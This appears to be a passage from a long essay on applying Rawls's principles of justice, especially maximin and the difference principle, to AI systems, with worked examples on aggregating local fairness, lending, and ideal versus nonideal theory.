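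Weidinger and colleagues also offered only two principles, and they suggested testing mixed ones. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had tested mixed principles decades earlier with 34 groups of five students, who had to agree on a principle before they knew their incomes. Twenty-three groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum, and only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible.

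### Language models behind the veil

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated that experiment with language models in place of the students. Each model played a college student, took turns to speak and remembered earlier rounds. The main test used Google's Gemini models, and two others used Chinese and American models:

| What the group agreed to do | Humans | Gemini | Chinese models | American models |
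|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Maximize average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Maximize the average, with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Maximize the average, with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Gemini most often chose the same principle as the students, but the Chinese models chose maximin almost as often. Language also made a difference in Deck and colleagues' experiment, where 30 of 34 groups reached an agreement in English but only 19 of 34 did in Spanish.

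In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues found similar differences when they asked four open models to choose a society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it. In the most unequal society the two incomes were $100,000 and $10,000, and in the most equal one everybody earned $40,000. Microsoft's Phi-4 consistently picked equality, as maximin requires, while Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 tended to pick societies with moderate inequality.

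Dong and colleagues then added social mobility, the chance of moving from the low income to the high one. The models chose the equal society in 190 of 400 answers, always with moderate or high mobility, never low. Mobility makes no difference where everyone earns the same, so the models seem to have responded to attractive wording rather than to the incomes it described.

Neuman proposes tests that could separate these explanations. A model might be reasoning about the worst off, or it might be averaging the opinions in its training data, repeating the views of educated institutions, or using the language of fairness that its developers rewarded. One test describes invented groups, such as "Orins" and "Belans", by their incomes, health and opportunities. If a model's choice changes when familiar names replace the invented ones, the model is reacting to the names. Another test makes a historically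 dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model protects it.

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały used a similar idea to test whether seven models could apply the theories of Rawls and his libertarian critic Robert Nozick to a society of sentient geometric shapes. One model applied them with sophistication, while others gave confused or generic answers.

Even a model that passed all of these tests would give Rawls's argument little independent support. The maximin argument is about what a self-interested person would be willing to risk, and a chatbot loses nothing when taxes rise or jobs disappear. Neuman hopes that models might be impartial because they have no class, race or property of their own, but this also leaves them with nothing to risk. A model can predict or imitate a self-interested person's choice, which is useful for exploring the argument, but people would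 still have to judge whether the prediction was right.

### A social contract written by an AI

Hutan Ashrafian has proposed that an AI write a society's social contract, the terms on which its members agree to live together. He argues that programmers can design an algorithm with no interest in being rich or powerful, whereas people find it hard to set such interests aside.

This conflicts with Rawls's account of where fair terms come from. He held that the people who cooperate under the terms must agree to them as free and equal citizens. A third party can't dictate them, even one that citizens built for that purpose.

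Ashrafian could reply that Rawls's parties are imaginary and that Rawls himself worked out what they would choose, so an AI might be able to do the same. This seems right, but it supports an argument for certain principles, not a contract. Rawls's readers can examine his reasoning and reject it. A population that simply lived under the algorithm's terms would not have agreed to anything. Neuman accepts a similar limit and would give language models only an advisory role.

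One could also ask whether an AI might take part as a citizen. Rawls thought citizens need two moral powers: the ability to form a view of what is good in life, and a sense of justice. *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains that a sense of justice involves understanding the principles, applying them, and being moved by them rather than complying only for strategic reasons. It interprets this last condition as keeping to the principles even if circumstances changed. Researchers could in principle test a machine for that, but a machine that passed would at most be one more participant, with no authority to write the contract for everyone else.

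Ashrafian allows the population to change the algorithm, which gives people some control. But they would need a fair way to decide on the changes, presumably with a veil of ignorance of their own. If they have one, they can use it to choose the principles themselves and no longer need the AI to write the contract.

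## Applying a principle for whole societies to single systems

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls called the difference principle a macro principle and said it was not meant for small decisions. He thought that a doctor deciding how to treat patients, or a university its students, would presumably need other principles. Most machine-learning systems are closer in scale to a university than to a society's constitution.

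*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), a paper on algorithmic fairness, uses "maxmin" for the rule that researchers put into algorithms and describes Rawls's difference principle as that rule applied in a particular context and under specific conditions. This distinction avoids misrepresenting Rawls, but a developer still needs to know whether the rule is useful outside the context he gave it.

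### Why Rawls restricted the principle

Rawls chose the basic structure partly because it affects people so deeply from birth. He also thought that a long series of fair bargains could produce an unfair society. For example, in a farming town where everyone trades honestly, families with good harvests might buy land from families with bad ones over several generations, until a few own nearly everything and the rest have to accept whatever wages they offer. Gabriel describes the same danger in modern markets, which could leave some people so badly off that they can no longer meaningfully consent to the institutions they live under.

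Stricter rules for individual bargains wouldn't prevent this. A farmer who sells a field can't foresee what the sale will do to the town in fifty years, and a rule that required him to would be too complicated to follow. Rawls therefore relied on institutions such as taxes and inheritance law to correct the overall distribution, and called the result background justice. Individuals and companies can then pursue their own aims within the rules.

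The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a society can maintain a particular distribution only by constantly interfering with voluntary exchanges. Rawls answered that the difference principle governs public rules, which people know in advance and can plan around, and not the exchanges themselves.

Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that a society can be unjust even though none of its institutions is unjust on its own, because of how they combine. He added that one apparent injustice can compensate for another, so the whole is less unjust than it would be with only one of them.

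### Whether fair systems add up to a fair society

Researchers who build the difference principle into one algorithm at a time seem to hope that many fair systems will make a fair society. But Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that a society can satisfy the principle in every separate decision and still violate it overall.

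Suppose a city uses two algorithms to choose between spending plans, and that the plans benefit two residents, Maria and Tom, by different amounts (in hundreds of dollars). The housing algorithm can choose a plan that gives Maria 1 and Tom 10, or one that gives them 2 each. The transport algorithm can choose a plan that gives Maria 10 and Tom 1, or one that gives them 2 each. There are four possible combinations:

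| Housing plan | Transport plan | Maria's total | Tom's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each | 2 each | 4 | 4 |
| Maria 1, Tom 10 | 2 each | 3 | 12 |
| 2 each | Maria 10, Tom 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Maria 1, Tom 10 | Maria 10, Tom 1 | 11 | 11 |

Both times, maximin picks the plan that gives each person 2, because the worse-off person would get only 1 under the other plan, so Maria and Tom end up with 4 each. If both algorithms had chosen the other plan, Maria and Tom would each have 11. Leximin makes the same choices here, since there are no ties to break.

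Neither team of developers could easily fix this alone. If the housing team switches to its unequal plan while the transport team keeps following maximin, the lowest total falls from 4 to 3. So unless the teams can coordinate, even developers who care only about the city-wide result have a reason to keep following maximin. This is also a small case of the compensating injustices that Rawls described, since the worst-off person does better under two unequal plans than under one.

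A simple inequality shows what local maximin does achieve:

lowest total ≥ lowest benefit from housing + lowest benefit from transport

This always holds, because nobody gets less than the minimum from either plan. Local maximin makes the right-hand side as large as possible, so it guarantees Maria and Tom at least 2 + 2 = 4 each. But under another combination of plans, the lowest total may be far above its guaranteed level.

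The two sides are equal if the same person does worst in both decisions. If Maria got less than Tom under every available plan, her total would always be the lowest. Choosing the best plan for her in each decision, as local maximin does, would therefore maximize the lowest total. Such cases may be fairly common. Speech recognizers, keyboards and hiring tools might all serve speakers of a minority dialect badly, and improving each tool for them would then also improve their overall position.

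The person whom one system serves worst might be well off in every other way. Suppose a lending model affects one person with $100,000 and another with $20,000. One design would bring the richer person $1,000 and the poorer person $3,000, while another would bring them $2,000 each. Maximin applied to the model alone selects the equal design because its smallest benefit is larger, which leaves the poorer person with $22,000 instead of $23,000. As *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out, Rawls was concerned with people's overall level of welfare. Naser's hiring simulation had a similar problem when it gave priority to men because the model was less accurate for them.

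These examples add up benefits in dollars. It is much less clear how to add the benefit of a better keyboard to that of a fairer bail decision, so in practice a developer might not be able to calculate the totals.

### Repeated risks and correlated systems

Local maximin can also be too cautious when the same person faces many decisions. Suppose a government must choose between two kinds of system for a series of decisions. System L gives a person 1, 2 or 5 units of benefit with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, for an average of 2.4. System S always gives 1.9. A government following maximin would choose S, because the worst result under L is 1.

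If the draws are independent, a person's good and bad luck will partly cancel out. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average, is about 1.36 for one draw from L. For n independent draws it grows only to 1.36 × √n, while L's average advantage over S grows to 0.5 × n. The advantage eventually outweighs the bad luck:

| Number of decisions | Total under S | Average total under L | L, one standard deviation below average | L, two standard deviations below average |
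|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 11.5 |
| 30 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 64.6 | 57.1 |
| 100 | 190.0 | 240.0 | 226.4 | 212.9 |

With 8 or more decisions, someone whose total is one standard deviation below average does better under L than under S. With 30 or more, the same is true of someone whose total is two standard deviations below average.

After ten decisions, about 9% of people would still have less under L than the 19 units that S guarantees. Someone who drew a 1 every time would have only 10 units, though the chance of this is about one in ten million. A strict maximin rule would require S because of that worst case. Rawls probably wouldn't, since he left out extreme cases.

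The result changes if each person gets the same draw every time. A false entry in a credit record, for instance, might count against someone with every lender, landlord and employer who checks it. Under L, a fifth of people would then get 1 every time. They would have 10 units after ten decisions instead of 19, and would fall further behind with each further decision. S would be better for them however long the series lasted.

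Most real cases presumably fall somewhere in between. If any two of a person's results have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

1.36 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With a correlation of 0.1, a person one standard deviation below average needs 26 decisions instead of 8 to do better under L. Above about 0.14, no number of decisions is enough. For someone two standard deviations below average, that threshold is only about 0.03. So even a weak tendency for the same people to be unlucky can make the cautious choice the right one for them.

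There are reasons to expect such a tendency. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who observes that a bad credit score can help cause the default it predicts, because lenders charge people with bad scores more. He also cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that public agencies collect more data about marginalized people when they claim benefits, and that this data then exposes them to more suspicion. These accounts explain how one bad result can lead to another, but they don't provide a correlation to compare with 0.14, and the correlation would vary from one set of systems to another.

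The aggregation objection is strongest where each person loses in some places and wins in others. It is therefore weaker in the case that critics of biased algorithms usually fear, where the same people lose everywhere.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm Learning Agents* offers some evidence that local maximin can help overall. In its simulations, societies of software agents harvest resources and gradually develop norms, or common standards of behavior. When the agents used maximin in their own decisions, the worst-off agent did better and social welfare was higher than in societies whose agents didn't use it. This is compatible with Franke's argument, because agents who consider the worst off can do better than agents who don't, even if a coordinated plan would do better still.

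### Whether other principles add up any better

Rawls's principle shares this problem with other theories of fairness. *Fairness and Aggregation* (Paseau and Saunders, 2015) proves that no non-trivial theory of fairness guarantees that fair parts make a fair whole. (A trivial theory would give nothing to anyone.) The theorem is about theories for dividing something among people with claims to it, such as creditors.

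*Theories of Fairness and Aggregation* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2018) uses two debtors to show that applying a principle to each case separately can give a different result from applying it to all cases together. John owes Ann £80 and Bob £40, but has only £60. Jack owes Ann £40 and Bob £80, but has only £90. If both men pay in proportion to their debts, Ann gets £40 from John and £30 from Jack, while Bob gets £20 and £60. Ann and Bob are each owed £120 in total, yet she receives £70 and he receives £80. A single debtor with the same combined debts and £150 would have paid them £75 each.

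John's debts show why other rules have the same trouble. We can split his case into two parts. In one he has £60 to pay a £60 debt to Ann, and in the other he has nothing to pay the remaining £20 he owes Ann and the £40 he owes Bob. Ann then gets £60 and Bob gets nothing. We can also split it so that he has £60 to pay £20 to Ann and £40 to Bob, and nothing to pay the other £60 he owes Ann. Ann then gets £20 and Bob gets £40. Suppose a rule pays out all the money and never pays anyone more than their claim. If its payments for the parts always added up to its payments for the whole, it would have to divide the same £60 in both ways.

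Wintein and Heilmann reply that the theorem depends on describing these problems as sets of claims. Their counterexample is the Shapley value, a method from the branch of game theory that studies groups. It starts from the amount each person could be sure of getting. Ann can be sure of £20 from John, because that is what would be left if he paid Bob in full. Each person's share is the amount their arrival adds to what the group can be sure of, averaged over the two orders in which Ann and Bob could arrive. Ann gets £40 from John and £25 from Jack, and Bob gets £20 from John and £65 from Jack.

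The Shapley value gives the same totals, £65 and £85, when it treats both debtors together, because the combined problem still includes what each creditor could have been sure of getting from each debtor. This refutes the claim that no theory of fairness can aggregate, but it is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks Ann and Bob should have received the same amount. Wintein and Heilmann also argue that a rule for dividing claims isn't defective just because it fails to aggregate.

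Some principles outside this debate extend more easily from single decisions to the whole. If one decision doesn't change the effects of another, maximizing the total benefit of each also maximizes the overall total. In the city example, this rule would choose both unequal plans and leave Maria and Tom with 11 each. But if both plans favored Tom, it would still choose them, leaving Maria with 2 and Tom with 20. Ordinary average-loss training adds up across decisions in the same way, and it also ignores how losses are distributed among people.

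Equal error rates within each system, the aim of many fairness metrics, don't guarantee equal error rates across systems. Suppose one speech recognizer is wrong 10% of the time for everyone and another is wrong 30% of the time for everyone. If group X sends 80% of its requests to the more accurate system and group Y sends only 20%, X's overall error rate is 14% and Y's is 26%, even though each system treats the groups equally.

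### Whether taxes would do more

Franke's article drew a published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). The response agrees that applying the principle locally isn't enough to make a society fair, and supports this with examples and simulations. It also considers what would be enough, and suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income might do more than changing algorithms.

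Taxes can make some choices that maximin forbids better for everyone. In the housing example alone, the city can choose a plan that gives Maria 1 and Tom 10, or one that gives them 2 each. If it chooses the unequal plan and taxes Tom 4, he still has 6. Even if administration uses up half of the tax, Maria receives 2 and ends up with 3, so both are better off than under the equal plan. But a developer can't collect taxes, and has to decide what to build even if the government never collects them.

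Gabriel gives another reason for not leaving everything to redistribution. He argues that technology helps produce inequality, and that designers can prevent some of it in ways that aren't possible later. This matters especially for self-respect, one of Rawls's primary goods. A basic income could compensate someone for a more expensive loan, but it would do much less for someone a court had wrongly kept in jail.

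### AI as part of the basic structure

Gabriel accepts that principles of distributive justice apply primarily to the basic structure, but thinks that many AI systems are now part of it. He describes major institutions as "sociotechnical", meaning that people and technology together determine how they work. When a court uses risk scores, for example, the scores change how judges behave, and so change who goes to jail.

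He finds two grounds in Rawls for applying these principles to a practice, and argues that both now apply to AI systems in courts, welfare offices and credit markets. The first is that society may need to regulate the practice to preserve background justice. Lending algorithms, for instance, turn people's past choices into future opportunities, and could let small disadvantages build up into large ones. The second is that the practice has profound and pervasive effects on people's prospects, as when a system decides who gets health care, housing or food assistance.

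Gabriel holds these systems to a demanding standard. A system is unjust if it makes the worst-off people worse off in absolute terms, even if it is cheaper or more efficient. Improving on the present situation isn't enough either, if a different design would have helped the worst off more. The system's owners must also be able to justify it publicly, and a company can't do that just by saying it is profitable. They should test the system beforehand and explain in ordinary language how well it works.

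Gabriel is less certain about other products. Search engines and recommender systems may profoundly affect what people believe and want, but he doubts that background justice depends on them in the same way. He notes that Rawls left the media out of the basic structure but still thought justice restricts how they operate, since citizens need a fair chance to influence politics. Companies outside the basic structure would have a similar duty not to undermine just institutions. An auto-complete model could satisfy that duty without maximizing any outcome for the group it serves worst.

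*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* agrees that Rawls's principles aren't meant to govern every algorithmic decision, but argues that they should apply below the level of a whole society, because companies' actions seriously affect how society works. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, also uses Rawls's idea of the basic structure, and concludes that regulation alone can't deal with the effects of digital systems and the power of the companies that provide them.

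Gabriel's standard doesn't imply that a company should train its model by maximin. The standard concerns the people who are worst off in a social practice once an AI system has become part of it, and they may not be the people for whom the model makes the most mistakes, who are the concern of worst-group loss, as in the lending example.

### Judging institutions together

The strongest case for putting the difference principle directly into an algorithm would be a system that ran most of a country's redistribution. Such a system might set everyone's taxes, pay all state benefits and adjust health insurance premiums each month, with an objective that the legislature had chosen and no way for anyone to opt out. It would do much of what Rawls expected tax law and welfare programs to do, and it could compare people's whole incomes instead of their results from one decision. Because it would handle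 all the transfers, it would also avoid the coordination problem that the two teams faced in the city example.

Rawls held that the major institutions affect people's prospects "as one scheme". Even a national benefits system is only one part of that scheme, alongside employers, landlords, schools and courts. If it pays poor tenants more and landlords raise their rents by the same amount, the tenants are no better off, however well the system performs on its own objective.

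Separate programs can interfere with each other too. Suppose that for each extra dollar a person earns, a housing program reduces its support by 50 cents, a food program by 40 cents and a childcare program by 30 cents. Each reduction may be a sensible way to direct money to the poorest families, but together they take $120 from someone who earns another $100. A single system running all three programs could detect and correct this, while three separate systems, each following maximin, might never do so.

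The difference principle can still apply to large systems even though it judges institutions jointly. To apply it, designers have to predict what will happen to the worst-off people once everyone else has reacted, and some public body has to coordinate systems that can't be improved one at a time. That is much harder than adding a term to a training objective, and the predictions will often be unreliable.

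Legal philosophers have a similar dispute about private law, which covers property, contracts and compensation for injuries. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Samuel Freeman discusses David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana's view that Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, should determine all three areas. Freeman has argued for a similar view, with modest differences. On a view like this, legislators could choose contract rules that benefit the worst off without requiring each contract to benefit them.

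The same division of labor might suit AI. A legislature could consider the worst off when it decides what data lenders may use or when they must let applicants appeal to a human. Each lender would then follow those rules and otherwise train its model as it liked. This respects Rawls's restriction and still gives his principle some influence over algorithms, though a lender could do much harm before legislators changed the law to prevent it.

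### Whether prediction treats people as free

In the Prindle Institute essay *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) argues that algorithms may be unable to meet Rawls's standard of fairness when they make decisions that affect the basic structure. Schultz takes the standard to cover such decisions, so this objection, unlike Franke's, isn't about scale.

Rawls thought that citizens must regard one another as free, meaning able to form and revise their own view of a good life and entitled to make claims on their institutions. Schultz argues that an algorithm can't regard anyone this way because it has no mind. It also works by treating human behavior as predictable. If a court denies bail because a program estimates a 75% chance that a defendant will flee, it is hard to see how the program has treated that person as free. Making the prediction probabilistic rather than certain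 doesn't seem to help.

The point about minds would apply equally to a tax code, which has no mind either, yet Rawls certainly thought that tax codes could be just. He judges rules by whether citizens who regard one another as free could accept them and the reasons for them. An algorithm could in principle be part of such rules.

The point about prediction is harder to answer. A person who knows the tax code can take it into account when deciding how much to work and what to buy, but a defendant who intends to return to court can't lower a score that depends on age and past arrests. This gives courts a reason to be much more careful with prediction than a music service needs to be, though it doesn't rule out every use.

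Schultz doubts that a human approving the decision is enough. A judge whose only reason is the score adds nothing. If the judge has other reasons and can explain them to the defendant, the decision might still be fair in Rawls's sense, provided those reasons treat the defendant as free.

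## Applying a theory for a just society in an unjust one

Rawls wrote his principles for what he called a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that the others do too, and lives under institutions that generally satisfy them. He admitted that existing societies are seldom well-ordered. Developers have to work in these existing societies, using data from them.

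### What Rawls assumed and why

Besides general compliance and favorable conditions, Rawls assumed that citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", which sets aside people who cannot take part because of severe illness or disability. All three assumptions are often false.

One of Rawls's examples shows why he started with the ideal case. Rival religious sects are arming for civil war, and the government bans guns. Anyone with a gun at home is guilty unless he can prove that somebody else put it there, so courts may convict some innocent people. Rawls thought citizens might accept this law if the penalties were mild, because the armed sects threaten their freedom more than the law does. He weighs liberty only against liberty, as his ideal theory requires, even though the theory assumes that such sects don't exist.

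In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren gives another reason to assume compliance. If we tested a principle in a society where many people ignored it, we couldn't tell whether to blame the principle or the people for a bad result. Theorists who start from how people actually behave may also accept too much of the status quo.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes two ways of simplifying. Abstraction leaves facts out, while idealization assumes things that are false. A road map that leaves out trees is an abstraction drivers can rely on, but one that shows a bridge nobody has built is an idealization that can mislead them. The veil of ignorance is an abstraction, since, as Rawls put it, "an absence of information is not misinformation". The assumption that people generally comply with the principles of justice is an idealization. In lending, a model abstracts when it ignores borrowers'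 hobbies, while a developer idealizes by assuming that past defaults reflect only the borrowers' own choices.

Sahlgren warns that the line between abstraction and idealization is often blurry, and argues that it is more useful to ask whether a simplification suits its purpose. For example, a theorist who leaves out the history of racial segregation has, strictly speaking, only abstracted, but readers may then reason as if segregation had never happened.

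### Why an ideal can mislead

Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, accused ideal theorists of neglecting "actual historic oppression and its legacy in the present". A theorist who starts by imagining a society without racism has little reason to ask how racism works or how to repair the damage it has done.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) takes an example from Elizabeth Anderson. Suppose nobody in a perfectly just society would pay attention to race. If we judge policies by how closely they resemble that society, affirmative action looks like an injustice and ending it looks like progress. But in a country that has treated people differently by race for generations, ignoring race may just preserve the effects of that treatment.

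Amartya Sen argued that a description of perfect justice is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing between imperfect options. It is insufficient because options can fall short in different ways, as when one country has free elections but widespread poverty and another has little poverty but no elections. It is unnecessary because we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which is the highest in the world. Rawls can answer the first point because he ranks liberty above income, but that ranking applies only under certain conditions.

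### Fairness metrics as small ideals

According to Fazelpour and Lipton, most researchers on algorithmic fairness practice ideal theory on a small scale. They imagine a fair result, such as a world in which race makes no difference to who gets a loan. They choose a metric for how far the actual result is from the fair one, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. Then they treat that gap as the problem and adjust the algorithm to shrink it.

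Rawls similarly thought that, in whole societies, we have a duty to remove injustices, beginning with the worst, and that we identify the worst by "the extent of the deviation from perfect justice". But he left measuring this deviation largely to intuition, and he limited the duty to what circumstances permit.

A metric that only compares groups misses any injustice that affects all of them. For example, a judge who refuses parole to everyone treats every group equally. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, gives the example of pricing algorithms that might harm all customers by learning to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Worst-group loss does better on the parole case because, if wrongly refusing parole counts as a loss, the loss is high for every group, including the worst off.

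Worst-group loss also does not account for the causes of disparities. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in American higher education. East Asian students are better represented than white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are worse represented because of such a history. A metric that leaves out history treats both gaps as the same kind of problem. Naser's hiring method gave priority to men for a similar reason, because it prioritized the group with the lowest accuracy regardless of the cause.

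Closing a gap can also hurt some of the people it is supposed to help. Lipton and other colleagues had studied algorithms that must admit men and women to a computer science program at equal rates without using gender as an input. Such an algorithm has to rely on clues to gender, like an applicant's chosen subfield. It favors applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalizes those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The overall gap closes, but women who apply to the most male-dominated subfields are worse off.

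We also can't tell from a gap who should fix it. If schools discriminate and an employer then hires the best-educated applicants, the employer's figures look bad, but the schools may be more to blame. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the theorem behind the COMPAS dispute in the same way. They find it unsurprising that a decision-maker who controls only its own predictions can't remove every inequality that society has produced. They also worry that companies will use a metric to avoid scrutiny. The hiring company Pymetrics, for example, used a single parity metric to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

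### When equal lending does harm

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning (2018)*, by Lydia Liu and four other researchers, asks what happens to borrowers after a bank satisfies a fairness metric. In its model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a bank has 900 applicants from a majority and 100 from a minority, and that past discrimination has left the minority with less money to repay loans:

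| Chance of repaying | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 20 |
| 70% | 180 | 20 |
| 30% | 180 | 60 |

The bank gains $1,000 from each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, so it expects to profit only from people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Without any constraint, it lends to 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority. If it has to lend to the same share of each group, it earns most by lending to 60% of each.

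Now suppose that repaying raises a score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The bank always lends to the applicants who are most likely to repay:

| Loans to the minority | Repaid | Defaults | Average change in the minority's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | +12.0 |
| 60 | 38 | 22 | −4.5 |

Equal lending lowers the minority's average score, which would have risen if the bank had pursued only profit. The minority does best with 40 loans, although the rates are still unequal at that number.

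Replacing equality with maximin wouldn't necessarily help. If the loss is defined as being refused a loan, a developer who cares only about the worst-off group will lend to all 100 minority applicants. Half of them will default, and the average score will fall by 37.5 points. This happens because the measure wrongly counts every loan as a benefit.

Ignoring a policy's later effects can also make fairness look more expensive than it is. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied policies that balance a lender's losses against fairness, including a version they call Rawlsian, which reduces the burden on the worst-off group. On past data, a fairer policy costs the lender more, but once the loans have changed people's scores, it can be better for the lender too.

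For the Rawlsian version, this happens if disadvantaged people become less costly customers when the lender lends to them at its break-even point than when it refuses them. In the invented example, someone with an 80% chance of repaying would gain 30 points on average, so the bank may have reason to lend a little beyond what is profitable today. Valdrighi and colleagues tested their account on FICO scores, which are widely used American credit scores. When they counted costs only for loans the lender made, policies that gave fairness a small weight did worse than fairer ones.

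Their results also suggest that a lender aiming for accurate predictions may do better because people have become less able to repay. Someone who is almost certain to default is easier to predict than someone who might repay.

In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) point out that bad credit can lead to more expensive loans and further defaults even if the lender judges everyone by the same relevant facts at every step.

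They add that an automated system evaluates people too late to provide the schooling that fair equality of opportunity requires. Researchers have therefore reinterpreted the principle to require equal success rates or equal error rates, assuming that talent and ambition are equally common in every group.

Rawls's ideal society would probably have fairly equal success rates, because everyone would have had a fair chance to develop their abilities. The bank that lends at equal rates copies this result without the fair chances that would have produced it. Philosophers call this the problem of the second best, where putting one part of an ideal in place can make things worse if another part is missing.

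### Ideals as long-term targets

Sahlgren accepts much of this criticism but doesn't think developers should give up ideals. Equal lending could be a long-term target that the bank approaches in steps. It might make 40 loans to the minority now, help the other 60 applicants build savings, and lend to more of them as they become able to repay. Sahlgren calls this a transitional approach.

Sen's comparative approach needs less theory, because the bank can rank the three policies by their effect on scores and choose 40 loans without knowing what a perfect lending system would look like. But if the bank compares only this year's results, it has little reason to pay for help that will take ten years to work. Sahlgren therefore wants developers to use both approaches, and to find out how past injustice shaped their data and what people will do with the model's output. For instance, a loan officer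 who distrusts the minority might override a fair prediction.

Ideal theory also leaves open what a fair lender should do when its competitors discriminate, because it assumes that they don't. Sahlgren lists three possible answers from the political theorist Richard North. The lender might owe only its own share of fair treatment, have to make up for what its competitors fail to do, or no longer owe fair treatment.

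The philosopher A. John Simmons defends Rawls much as Sahlgren defends ideals in machine learning. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, summarizes Simmons's view that nonideal theory should move a society toward full justice by steps that are morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to succeed. On this view, a good step may leave a particular injustice alone for now if attacking it would make full justice harder to reach. Simmons concedes that Rawls was vague about all three conditions.

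Critics and defenders of ideal theory disagree less than they seem to. Fazelpour and Lipton don't reject ideals. They follow Anderson in treating an ideal as a hypothesis about what would solve a problem, which people should revise if the problem persists. Rawls allowed that new general knowledge about society might change his principles, but a policy's failure under unjust conditions wouldn't by itself count against them. If equal lending still harmed borrowers after twenty years, Anderson would have reason to question the ideal, while a defender could say that society wasn't ready for it. Neither side has a reason to close the lending gap immediately regardless of how doing so affects borrowers.

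### Structural injustice

Silva thinks Rawls is the wrong philosopher for problems such as racist or sexist AI and prefers Iris Marion Young. Young regarded racism and sexism as structural, meaning that institutions, social norms and ordinary habits keep some groups at a disadvantage even when nobody intends it.

Silva illustrates this with a lesson from 1968, in which the Iowa teacher Jane Elliott told her pupils that blue-eyed people were better than brown-eyed people and gave the blue-eyed children extra playtime. Silva imagines that Elliott also moves the brown-eyed children to a back corner, and that weeks later she has stopped looking there when she asks a question, so she never sees a bright brown-eyed girl raise her hand. Amazon built a recruiting tool that similarly overlooked women, because it had learned from the résumés of past employees, who were mostly men.

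Adjusting such a tool's scores wouldn't reveal the habits that produced them. Young stressed the importance of groups where people compare their experiences and name treatment that others don't notice. Developers can't test for a harm that nobody has described, so they could learn from these groups what to look for.

On Silva's reading, Rawls would call the classroom unjust only because it fails to realize his two principles, not because of the prejudice itself. This is less damaging to Rawls than it sounds, because if we treat the classroom as a small society, as Silva does, the favoritism violates fair equality of opportunity and the public humiliation attacks the social bases of self-respect. Rawls also wrote that people can't easily accept hardships from "cultural and ethnic discrimination". But his principles don't explain how the teacher stopped seeing the girl, which anyone who wants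 to fix the classroom needs to know.

Silva also objects that, on Simmons's reading, Rawls would forbid ending the favoritism if doing so provoked the blue-eyed children to beat up the others. A follower of Young would presumably also hesitate to end it in that case. Silva more convincingly points out that Rawls defines the least advantaged by income. A developer who applies the difference principle to races or genders therefore needs an additional argument.

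### When the principles conflict with their own conditions

Rawls's theory is usually stated as two ranked principles that put liberty ahead of income without exception. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls these principles a special case of a more general conception of justice, which requires all primary goods, including liberty, to be equal unless an inequality benefits everyone. The general conception would allow people to give up some political rights for a large enough economic gain.

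The ranking forbids this exchange once a society can establish the basic liberties effectively. Until then, Rawls allows the society to limit them, but only as far as necessary to prepare for a time when everyone can enjoy them. He says that the parties choose the ranking for favorable conditions, and that the ranked principles may "no longer hold" under other conditions. In his Tanner Lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, he later gave new grounds for the priority of liberty but left the order of the principles unchanged.

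Lundgard's two requirements, being true to the theory and applying it under the conditions it was made for, can therefore conflict. Suppose the government of a very poor country uses an algorithm to divide a budget of 100. Courts and polling stations for the whole country would cost 90, and preventing famine in the countryside would cost 60. If the developer makes liberty an absolute constraint, the algorithm spends 90 on courts and polling stations and leaves 10 for food. This follows the ranking exactly but doesn't prevent the famine, and people who are starving can hardly use their right to vote.

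Rawls thought that a society may have to satisfy certain material needs before liberty takes full precedence. The government could instead spend 60 on food and 40 on courts and elections in the towns. This breaks the ranking as people usually state it, but the theory might recommend it if it leads to elections everywhere and the people who must wait to vote could accept the delay.

The exception that permits limits on liberty is narrow. Rawls thought that unequal political rights might conceivably have been permissible in the eighteenth century, but that the conditions of the time did not excuse slavery, serfdom or religious intolerance. He did imagine a possible exception for slavery, in which city-states that had always killed their prisoners of war agreed to enslave them instead, as a step toward exchanging them. Anyone who proposes a limit must also consider it from the position of those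 who would have less liberty.

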